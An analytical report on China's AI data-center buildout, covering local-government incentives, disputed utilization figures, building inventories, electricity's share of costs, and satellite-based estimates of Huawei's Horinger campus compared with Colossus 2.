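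The academy also estimates that China's AI centers supplied 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. But about 434,000 chips running all year would supply that total, and Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million AI chips in 2024 alone. The estimate must leave out most of the country's chips, probably including many that large internet companies run for themselves. Those companies report little spare capacity. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that hardly a chip in the company's cloud servers was idle, according to Huxiu.

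Guancha distinguishes five measures that writers call utilization: how many racks hold equipment, how many machines are switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of that use advances a training run, and how much capacity the owner has sold. It also fairly criticizes a JPMorgan report for citing an estimate that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centers stand idle, since the figure combines ordinary cloud halls with AI centers. An analyst can use the 30 percent figure as a sign of weak demand at many local centers, but not as the share of China's AI chips that a training effort could borrow.

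### Why local governments build without customers

Local officials and computing companies work toward different targets. According to Huxiu, superiors judge officials by the investment they attract and the racks and petaflops they install. Companies look at the hourly price of chip time, the share of racks they can fill and the cost of running a model. A new hall adds to local investment as soon as construction starts, even if no customer ever arrives, and the losses may appear only after the official has moved to another post. Xi Jinping has complained about officials who leave such debts behind. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, quotes Xi asking about AI, computing power and electric cars: "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

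The tax system strengthens the preference for construction because large tenants usually pay their taxes elsewhere. Wang proposed in 2022 that eastern and western cities share the resulting tax revenue and economic output.

Designation as a hub brings prestige and investors. Within months of the program's launch, Qingyang had started seven projects worth 1.98 billion yuan and was laying out a computing park of more than 1,100 hectares. It planned to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023. The cluster had just over 110,000 in October 2026, apparently still short of that goal almost three years after the deadline. According to Groenewegen-Lau, the authorities in Zhongwei cleared land for an industrial park by relocating farmers who grew wolfberries and watermelons.

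Places without the hub designation have also built data centers, hoping to earn it. Shaanxi, which is not a hub, has built 22 large data centers and three big-data parks with the help of subsidies, according to The Strategist. Local governments do not need central approval for each project.

By 2026 the competition had reached towns and counties. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports that Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan by 2030 on a computing park on a barren island. In Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, the first half of a 5-billion-yuan center has opened with 15,000 petaflops of computing power. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 15,000 H100s. Local officials say the center will train new AI models and support drug development. A county government can therefore produce a site that looks like a serious training center in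 size and stated purpose.

Local governments attract builders with cheap rent, tax breaks and housing support. They also give customers computing vouchers that cover part of the bill for rented chips. According to Lian (2026), Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for its computing and AI industry, including 50 million for vouchers, and has set up a 3-billion-yuan investment fund. The Strategist notes that richer cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer more generous vouchers than the west, which keeps some customers using data centers nearby.

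Private companies have had their own reasons to announce projects. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, a summary of reporting by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, quotes leasing executive Zhou Yu as saying that many listed companies never intended to enter the computing business and used it only to raise their share prices.

Subsidies can't remove all the reasons customers stay away. Communications Weekly, a newspaper under MIIT, identified three bottlenecks in March 2026, according to Irene and Nick:

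- Some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose computing, which is of little use to AI developers.
- Long-distance links are slow enough that many eastern companies hesitate to move their work.
- The west lacks advanced chips and people who can run them.

Slow links matter little for training at a single site, but the shortage of chips and skilled staff would hold back a frontier training effort even more than an ordinary cloud business.

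Cheap electricity also matters less for AI than planners assumed. The NDRC justified the program partly by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but operating costs exclude the chips and the building. Irene and Nick cite a colleague's estimate that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site.

A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that government-built centers often had to use Chinese chips and software, which worked with only certain models, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024). Customers who wanted to train foreign models needed Nvidia chips and went elsewhere. Chinese chips and software have improved since, so this obstacle is probably smaller now.

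### Zhangjiakou and Guizhou

Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University has visited and mapped several of the clusters. In November 2025 he published an account of a trip to Zhangjiakou that began with a 40-minute high-speed train ride from Beijing to a "sleepy station". Zhangjiakou's closeness to Beijing helps explain why the cluster has attracted private money. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, an earlier survey by Stokols, notes that Alibaba opened a large facility in the north of Zhangjiakou in 2016, well before the program began. Tencent and the data center company Chindata later built in Huailai, a county on Beijing's border, and state telecom operators followed.

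Energy companies have joined them. Caixin's *Chinese Industrial Hub Stakes Future on Green, High-Tech* (2025) describes a 20-billion-yuan intelligent computing center under construction in Zhangjiakou whose developer is a renewable energy firm. That price is consistent with a large training site, but a company with wind and solar power to sell has reason to build the center even if it doesn't plan to train a model.

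The survey also shows that announcements can far outpace construction. Using news reports and company statements, Stokols found that planned and opened data centers in the hubs added up to almost 75 percent of the program's expected 400 billion yuan, or nearly 300 billion yuan, including some centers where construction had not begun. That total is about seven times the direct investment that officials reported in mid-2024, though part of the gap probably reflects different definitions.

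The Guizhou hub has had a decade of building. Journalists from the news agency AFP visited its Gui'an zone in July 2026, and The Straits Times published their report as *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026). Huawei's largest data center there resembles a European town, with a clock tower and an arched bridge, and gives off a constant low hum. Street vendors served its workers at lunchtime. Residents told the reporters that roads, trade and nearby jobs had improved. The reporters quoted only a handful of residents, and China tightly controls criticism of central policy, but visitors can verify benefits such as new roads and universities.

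The Strategist reports that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centers despite heavy subsidies. The province's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to researchers at DSET, a Taiwanese institute. In 2024 Guizhou ranked 30th for its ratio of debt to revenue, among the worst in China. It borrowed for many things besides data centers, so the debt doesn't measure their cost. But Guizhou's example shows that a province can keep building for years without a commercial return, so continued construction doesn't prove that a data center has paying customers.

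### The number of centers and the value of the label

Counts of intelligent computing centers vary with the definition. *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (Liu Yuying, 2024) reports that a China Telecom institute counted more than 250 built or under construction in June 2024. Science and Technology Daily reported nearly 150 in operation and nearly 400 more under construction or planned in late 2024. Huxiu, citing the National Data Administration, reports more than 500 in operation in June 2026 and nearly 400 more on the way. If the last two counts are comparable, the number in operation more than tripled in about 18 months.

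Many of these projects are very local. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, once planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. Huxiu found 458 tenders for such centers in 2024. If the national AI capacity of July 2026 were spread evenly over 500 centers, each would have about 4,900 petaflops, or some 5,000 H100s. The typical center must be smaller, because a few giant campuses raise the average.

The label "intelligent computing center" is therefore weak evidence of a frontier training effort. Even on the generous assumption that five of the 500 centers took part in one, a center picked at random would have a 1 percent chance of being among them. A center's size is more informative. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology says that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, whereas a center with about 100 petaflops can adapt existing models or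 serve them to users. But a building's size indicates only how many chips its owner could install, and the hall meant for 100,000 chips was missing most of them.

### Full centers and later tenants

Journalists look for empty halls because they make a story, and officials and operators prefer to publicize full ones, so neither set of examples is a random sample. The academy's 2025 study lists a computing center in Ningbo with utilization above 80 percent, and another in Lichuan, a small city in the mountains of Hubei, that was more than 80 percent full within three months.

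One of the busy centers is in Qingyang, where a company called Yisuan has run a 10,000-chip cluster at nearly 80 percent of capacity since 2024, according to the news site Huanqiu. Customers include the company behind the photo app Meitu, which uses the cluster to generate images. The cluster has 2,500 petaflops, which equals only about 2,500 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. An AI center in western China can be busy and have 10,000 chips but still be far below frontier scale.

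Many reports of idle centers also predate a surge in demand. Huxiu's July article says China's daily use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. Caixin Global reports that demand in Ulanqab had already jumped in late 2023, and that Alibaba Cloud ran out of capacity there. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that halls built for AI fill quickly despite high vacancy elsewhere. Some machines remain idle despite this growth. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, said in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Customers want particular chips at particular times and places, and an idle hall may not meet any of these requirements.

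Empty data centers can still become useful years later. Sixth Tone compares China's dormant centers to the fiber-optic cable that American companies laid in the 1990s, much of which sat unused after the dot-com crash and later carried modern internet traffic. The comparison fits the buildings and power lines better than the chips, which lose their value within a few years.

A data center in Zhongwei has already switched from storage to AI computing. At the end of 2020 nearly half of its racks were empty, and its owner, Xiyun, was losing storage customers to newer rivals. Xu and Jiao describe in *从存到算,百人团队“算”出近2亿营收* how the company bought AI equipment and turned away its remaining storage customers to make room. Revenue fell from 30 million yuan to less than 10 million in 2022, then climbed to nearly 200 million as AI customers arrived. An analyst who had classified the site as a storage center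 in 2020 would have needed new evidence about its equipment to notice the switch.

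## Inventories of buildings and tenants

An inventory can record such a switch if its compilers keep it up to date. It lists data centers building by building, with each one's location, owner, IT power, opening date and, where possible, tenant. The entries add up to a total for a hub or the country, and anyone who has the inventory can see which buildings make up that total. Outsiders can't do this with an official total.

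### Building the list

Entries often begin with a planning document. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is investing $614 million in an AI data center near Datong in Shanxi, which borders Inner Mongolia, according to the Chinese technology outlet Bianews. The provincial government's blueprint includes six two-story data center buildings with 15,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each, according to the South China Morning Post. That comes to 187 megawatts, or about 75,000 standard racks.

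Twelve kilowatts per cabinet is enough for one server with eight H100s or for a well-filled rack of ordinary machines, so we can't tell from the blueprint which the cabinets will hold. The $614 million price comes to $3.3 million per megawatt, while a finished site full of AI chips costs more than ten times as much per megawatt. The money must therefore be mostly for buildings and power equipment, and any large stock of AI chips would be a separate purchase.

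Compilers then check whether anyone is building, often with satellite images. Their estimates can differ widely even in the United States, where public records are better. The firm Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected there in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis, which has trained an image-recognition model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, found more than that under construction at just two companies.

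The tenant is usually the hardest entry to fill in, but job advertisements and company registers help. In August 2026 the South Korean site iNews24, citing the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that DeepSeek was hiring electrical, cooling and construction engineers in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab. ByteDance had set up subsidiaries in Ulanqab and Zhongwei on July 21, each with more than 200 million yuan in capital and registered to lease commercial property. Clues like these link a company to a city but not to a particular building.

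### The size of the national fleet

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed inventory of China's data centers. It puts their capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, across more than 1,000 facilities and 60 operators. About 20 more gigawatts have delivery dates, and companies have announced about 30 beyond that. The firm's figure for the United States is 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

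Published estimates of China's capacity differ 15-fold, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count. In his survey of the hubs, Stokols cited about 400 cloud data centers for all of China and thought 700 might be closer, yet Jiangsu alone reported 284 data centers at the end of 2025. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the official total of 15.56 million standard racks would come to 39 gigawatts, 60 percent more than the SemiAnalysis figure. Officials may include thousands of small server rooms that a list of 1,000 facilities leaves out.

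The research group Epoch AI keeps a much narrower list, of the world's largest AI data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the list had more than 60 sites in July 2026, only three of them Chinese. The list is useful for finding possible training sites, but not for estimating how much China builds.

Electricity use provides a rough check on the 24 gigawatts. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, expects data centers' demand to rise 151 percent to 329 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star. That implies a starting demand of about 131 terawatt-hours, or an average of 15 gigawatts. At a PUE of 1.3, the computers would draw 11 or 12 gigawatts, about half the capacity SemiAnalysis counts, which is believable for an industry with many half-empty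 halls. But estimates of data centers' share of China's electricity range from 0.9 to 2.7 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, so the check rules out only the extreme capacity estimates and can't distinguish between 24 gigawatts and 39.

SemiAnalysis sells this data as a counterpart to its global *Datacenter Industry Model*, which is for cloud companies, chip vendors and investors. The article announcing the China inventory includes the sales team's address. The firm therefore has a commercial reason to stress how wrong other estimates are, but also a reason to be accurate, because its customers use its numbers to make investments. Outsiders can't check the list building by building without paying, whereas Stokols published the data behind his smaller inventory. The 24-gigawatt figure still seems to be the best single estimate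 of the fleet.

ByteDance occupies about a fifth of delivered capacity, or roughly 5 gigawatts, and rents nearly all of it. State telecom carriers own about a third. The two shares can overlap because a carrier may be ByteDance's landlord. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu use both their own buildings and rented ones, and Huawei builds almost everything it uses in China, according to Bianews.

An inventory compiled from stock-market filings would miss most of ByteDance's space, because the company and several of its largest landlords are private. Only two Chinese data center landlords, GDS and VNET, are listed in the United States. They signed 1.3 gigawatts of large orders in the first half of 2026, but Everlyn and colleagues find that the two companies have won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba since 2024.

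A frontier training effort could also go unnoticed in national capacity totals. A hundred thousand H100s need about 150 megawatts, or 3 percent of ByteDance's 5 gigawatts of data-center capacity, so the company could start such an effort without visibly changing the country's total or its own.

### Empty halls and a shortage of AI capacity

SemiAnalysis finds both high vacancy and a shortage of AI capacity in China's data-center market, and traces both to the industry's history. American landlords built their businesses on campuses of several hundred megawatts for a few very large tenants. In China, state carriers held most of the market in the 2010s, and the industry built first for retail customers, who rent space in small amounts.

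Halls of that kind are poorly suited to AI. A hall with 1,000 racks wired for 5 kilowatts each has 5 megawatts in total. That could power 125 racks of H100 servers at 40 kilowatts each if the owner replaced the wiring and cooling, but the other 875 rack positions would stay empty. A hundred thousand H100s would need 30 such halls. A large AI customer will therefore usually prefer a new building, even in a city with many vacant racks.

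The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, also wrote in *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) that supply was growing while the market's shortfall kept widening. Location and an operator's reputation matter too. In May 2025, S&P Global wrote that utilization in and around Beijing and Shanghai was often 70 percent or more, and that smaller operators lacked the track record to win contracts from the largest customers.

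Inner Mongolia has probably changed since then. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues visited in September 2026 and, in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026), rejected the common view that the region's data halls are empty. Ulanqab's fast-growing electricity use supports their account. A city can thus have real demand for new AI halls and still have many vacant racks, so vacancy alone is no reason to suspect that a new building has a hidden purpose.

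### The dispute over whether computing moved west

In ChinaTalk, Irene and Nick call the program "fake". Their main evidence is a ranking of provinces based on data that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published in 2025. Hebei comes first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of the ten are eastern, and only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are among the program's four remote hubs.

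They argue that most growth is on the edges of rich eastern cities. Beijing's data centers are spreading into Hebei, Shanghai's into nearby parts of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, and those of the southern coast into cheaper parts of Guangdong. One reason is the supply of skilled workers. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 percent of data center talent was in north, east and south China. But north China, as usually defined in China, includes Inner Mongolia, so the figure suggests a shortage of workers in Gansu more than in Ulanqab, which is in Inner Mongolia.

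BloombergNEF sees data-center development moving inland. Its research, published on September 8, 2026, puts more than half of China's project pipeline in the north and northwest, including Inner Mongolia. It expects that region to pass Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers by 2028 and become the largest source of computing capacity. By 2030, the region could have a third of the capacity in active use. Tan and colleagues count 25 gigawatts of announced projects in Inner Mongolia alone, more than SemiAnalysis's figure for all existing data-center capacity in China.

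The academy's ranking and BloombergNEF's forecast disagree partly because they cover different periods. The ranking covers computing already installed by 2025, while the forecast mostly covers buildings that don't exist yet. BloombergNEF itself says that the north and northwest have a much smaller operating fleet than the established centers. The ranking also became outdated quickly. By the end of 2025, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou each reported more computing power than Jiangsu. If all three provinces used the same number format, the two inland provinces had overtaken Jiangsu, which the academy had ranked above them.

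The forecast also puts two thirds of active capacity outside the north and northwest in 2030. BloombergNEF ranks the Yangtze River Delta first for competitiveness, based on factors including network connections, land permits and available energy. An analyst can therefore accept both that most capacity will stay elsewhere and that the largest new campuses are going to Inner Mongolia.

Most of the remaining dispute is about what "west" means. A reader replied to ChinaTalk that in Chinese economic policy the word often means less-developed regions, not just the geographic west, and that the aim is to relieve crowded coastal cities. This is a fair reading of the program, which put three of its eight hubs in the east. Hebei, which leads the ranking, contains Zhangjiakou, one of the program's clusters. The planners would count a new data hall there as a success, even though Irene and Nick would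 count it as overspill from Beijing.

Ulanqab's boom could also support either account. The city is small, inland, and in a poorer region, but it is only 350 kilometers from Beijing, and signals reach the capital in under 5 milliseconds, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026). Gansu and Ningxia are a better test of whether computing will move to the remote west. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* describes many western sites as still devoted to general-purpose computing and storage, and places the most advanced ones in rich cities.

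Two disagreements remain after allowing for differences in dates and definitions. The first is whether the program caused companies to move to Inner Mongolia or they would have gone anyway. An inventory can't settle this because it records where buildings are, not why they are there. The second is how much of the pipeline companies will finish.

The pipeline probably overstates what will be built. In May 2026 projects already operating made up only 7.46 percent of planned computing investment in Inner Mongolia, according to Trivium China, so completing the plans would mean more than a tenfold expansion. Funding is also limited. Recent AI campuses cost $38 million a megawatt. At that price, the 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) that the NDRC expects by 2030 would pay for about 16 gigawatts of fully equipped AI sites, less than a third of the 50 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis lists as scheduled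 or announced. The rest would have to consist of cheaper, ordinary data centers, be built after 2030, or not be built at all.

Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* is consistent with a mixed buildout. Rystad expects AI and high-performance computing to account for 48 percent of capacity by 2030, up from 39 percent, which would still leave more than half for other work.

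BloombergNEF also reports that large projects now need national approval before construction begins. If officials enforce the rule, approval of a new campus will be better evidence of the central government's interest than older permits were, though it still won't show what the campus is for.

### The electricity bill of a 400-megawatt AI site

A worked example supports the estimate Irene and Nick cite for electricity's share of the cost. Suppose a site with 400 megawatts of IT power runs at full load for three years.

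With a PUE of 1.3, the site draws 520 megawatts and uses about 13.7 billion kilowatt-hours over three years (26,280 hours). At 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $0.8 billion.

Building and equipping the site costs far more than the electricity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates $8.4 billion for a campus with 221 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts. Both come to about $38 million per megawatt, or $15 billion for 400 megawatts. At that rate, electricity is about 5 percent of the three-year total.

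Electricity's share of the total cost depends mainly on the price of chips, which companies rarely disclose. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a 400-megawatt site in China at $2.4 billion, plus $4.2 billion to fill it with Huawei systems or $13.8 billion with Nvidia's H200 chips. It puts the electricity bill at only $350 million because it assumes that the site draws 60 percent of its power on average and counts cooling within the 400 megawatts. Even with the cheaper Huawei systems and the full $0.8 billion bill, electricity is about 11 percent of the total.

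Regional differences in electricity prices are therefore small compared with the cost of the site. Ulanqab's lowest rate, about 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, would save about $110 million over three years compared with a rate of 6 cents. Sinolytics reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer electricity subsidies of up to 50 percent to large facilities that use domestic chips. Halving the bill would save about $400 million, less than 3 percent of the $15 billion investment. If the site opened two months late, a company that already had its chips would lose about $800 million, because the investment is spread over only 36 months.

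A company that builds ordinary storage typically rents the halls to customers who bring their own servers and disks, so electricity is a much larger share of its spending.

| 400 MW of IT power over three years | AI site, chips included | Storage halls, customers' own equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Building and equipping | about $15 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| Electricity at full load | about $0.8 billion | about $0.8 billion |
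| Electricity's share | about 5% | about 25% |

Halls also last much longer than chips. Over ten years, the electricity would cost about $2.7 billion, more than the halls. Storage customers can wait for their data and have little reason to pay extra for a particular building, so a landlord with cheap power can attract them with lower prices. The NDRC's 70 percent figure is a sensible guide for storage, but not for AI.

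A landlord that builds for AI has similar costs if the tenant supplies the chips. But the tenant is about to install equipment worth several times as much as the building, so it will pay for early delivery.

The calculation weakens the case that cheap power explains AI campuses, but it doesn't rule out other reasons to build inland. AI companies also need a lot of power in one place, soon. BloombergNEF expects energy quotas and high prices to constrain data centers in the Yangtze River Delta, and in some parts of China the grid connection takes longer to build than the data center. Inner Mongolia may attract AI companies because it can supply hundreds of megawatts at once, even if the discount would matter little to them.

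### Tenants and landlords

Landlords can have their own reasons for choosing a site, as the energy firm building in Zhangjiakou does. Envision, a wind turbine maker, owns the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, which SemiAnalysis visited. It is building wind farms and a dedicated power line to supply the campus, and its blade factory is across the road. Returns on data centers are low, but Tan and colleagues explain that the facilities create demand for the power and equipment Envision already produces.

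The tenant is better evidence of what a building is for. A company like ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek might have a use for a hundred thousand AI chips, but a bank has no obvious use for that many. Stokols found mainly state telecom carriers and national banks around Horinger, including planned centers for the Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank and the China Construction Bank. Ulanqab, which has much the same climate, wind and policy, had attracted more private companies, among them Apple, Huawei and the video company Kuaishou.

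Knowing a data center's tenant doesn't establish how the tenant uses it. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users, and the company also stores and delivers enormous amounts of video. It could fill a very large campus with AI serving and ordinary storage without training any models there. A ByteDance lease is much stronger evidence than an Inner Mongolian address that a site trains frontier models, but it should still leave an analyst far from certain.

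The tenant is often a guess. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the owner and user of the chips at VNET's Ulanqab campus but marks both entries "speculative". VNET has said only that the campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training-related requests. Epoch AI lists Huawei as the owner of the chips at Horinger without that qualification, but Huawei sells cloud computing, so its customers may be using them. A landlord's accounts can narrow the possibilities. Chindata, for example, has earned most of its revenue from ByteDance, so ByteDance is a reasonable first guess for an unnamed Chindata tenant.

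One campus may also serve several tenants. Envision plans up to 800 megawatts at the Galaxy campus, in four phases custom-designed for two internet companies. If the companies split the capacity evenly, each will have 400 megawatts. An analyst who treated the campus as one company's training site would then overstate that company's capacity there by a factor of two. The first phase, delivered in August 2026, has 120 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 H100s if one tenant filled it with AI chips.

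The opposite error is also possible, because a company can rent neighboring halls from different landlords. Bianews reports that ByteDance signed a 500-megawatt agreement with VNET in 2026, and VNET is only one of its landlords. Lists that mix landlords and tenants can also count a building twice. Rystad Energy attributes about 10 gigawatts of projects around Ulanqab to companies including VNET (under its old name, 21Vianet), Huawei and ByteDance. If ByteDance rents from VNET there, some of that capacity may be counted under both companies. To estimate how many chips ByteDance could gather in Ulanqab, an analyst would need to add up its halls across all its landlords and exclude those used by other tenants.

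## Satellite images of two Inner Mongolia campuses

Satellite images can help an analyst decide which of those halls to count. A hall full of AI chips gives off far more heat than the same hall full of ordinary servers, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate power and computing capacity from these images. Epoch AI has applied the method to two of the largest AI campuses in Inner Mongolia, Huawei's at Horinger and VNET's in Ulanqab.

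The images show construction better than activity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's project, describes a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its developer announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. An analyst can check a Chinese developer's announcement the same way, without access to the site.

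### From an image to a number of chips

Analysts usually learn of a data center from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database, and then search images of the area for the exact location. Starting from the images alone is much harder because, as the Federation of American Scientists warns, a large data hall can look like any other large industrial building. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, but counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters.

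Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units are rectangular, with fans on top, and stand on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators are plain boxes in a row along the building, usually diesel-powered.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is usually an open yard of electrical equipment, while in China a building often covers it and only the cables show.

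The next step is to estimate power from the cooling units. A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating water and has a few large fans. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small ones. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

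IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling must also remove. To get the whole facility's power, the group assumes a full-load PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

The model can be accurate, as it was for a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts.

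Analysts seldom know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was acquiring a few months before the building opened. The number of chips follows from the power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment that surround the AI chips. For chips that Nvidia didn't make, they multiply to 1.74. A chip that draws 1,000 watts therefore takes up 1,740 watts of IT power, and 100 megawatts would run about 57,000 of them. The last step converts the chips to a common unit:

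H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The calculation divides by the peak speed of one H100. Only the cooling capacity comes from the image. The rest depends on product data sheets, estimates of chip sales and assumptions about how full the building is.

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's prediction was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This test somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Going by manufacturers' specifications, an estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment.

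### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus has three zones, called West, South and North. Builders began clearing land in all three on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony, and demolished villages to make room. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found nearly identical three-story buildings in each zone. Shape or floor area alone would give an analyst no reason to treat the halls differently.

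The North and South zones have very different cooling equipment. In an image from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no visible cooling at all. Two buildings in the South zone have many more units. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so the North buildings, with so little cooling, are unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye left these buildings out of their estimate.

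This is the clearest published case of distinguishing AI halls from other halls within one hub. The three zones have the same owner, climate, policy, starting date and building design, so little except the intended equipment could explain the difference in cooling. If the compilers had assumed that every hall on an AI campus holds AI chips, they would have wrongly counted the North zone as AI capacity.

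There are two other possible explanations for the North zone. Huawei may not have finished installing the cooling there. The equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, but Building 4, a hall in the South zone, went longer than that without all its cooling towers. Its structure was otherwise complete in February 2025, and its surroundings were mostly paved and landscaped by June, but Epoch AI first reports the added towers in an image from March 2026. The North halls might also draw in cold outside air through their walls, which would leave little to see from above. But then Huawei would be using two cooling designs for the same type of building on one campus. The North zone most likely holds ordinary servers or nothing yet, and an analyst should check it again every few months.

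The images also show signs that some halls in the West and South zones are running. Several cooling fans have colored "ghosts" around them because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment, and the blades turn in between. An image from March 2026 shows what looks like water vapor above the towers of Building 1, and in May there were cars outside Building 4. The fans and vapor are good evidence that the cooling is on, but the cars are weak evidence because they show only that people are at the site. None of these signs shows how much work the computers are doing.

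The table gives what each building adds to Epoch AI's running totals.

| Building | Zone | Operational from | Added IT power | Added H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

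The first three rows add up to the campus's current size, 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

Cottier and Bye identified the chips from Huawei's own documents, which describe servers on the campus designed mainly for training and running large models. They then matched each building's opening date to estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave them an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 910Cs would be about 11 percent of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for the company's flagship campus.

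### 286, 216 or 170 megawatts

Cottier and Bye write that the campus has "up to 286 megawatts" of IT power for AI, while Epoch AI's directory of data centers lists 170 megawatts, based on the same images.

The visible cooling on Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 could support 286 megawatts if every rack were full. For its directory, Epoch AI multiplies this capacity by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy across the Horinger New Area. The result, 217 megawatts, is close to the directory's 216 megawatts for late December 2026, when Building 2 should open. Without Building 2, the total is 170 megawatts.

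The 170-megawatt figure is the better measure of the power in use today, and it corresponds to the 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 286-megawatt figure is more useful for judging how many chips Huawei could add without putting up another building.

### The gap with Colossus 2

The world's largest AI data center by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that it has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power. Huawei's campus has about 7 percent as much computing capacity. An Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic has since overtaken Colossus 2 in power, with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

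Power explains only part of the gap. Huawei's campus has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2, but it also supports only about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. The rest of the gap comes from the chips, since an Nvidia chip at Colossus 2 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. In theory, a training run that took one month using all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months using all of Huawei's campus.

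The American estimate is also more reliable. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, reported in a stock-market filing that the first phase of Colossus 2 had about 110,000 processors drawing 210 megawatts. Epoch AI had counted 121 chillers at the site in September 2025, enough for 200 megawatts. The analysts had to infer the number of chips at Horinger.

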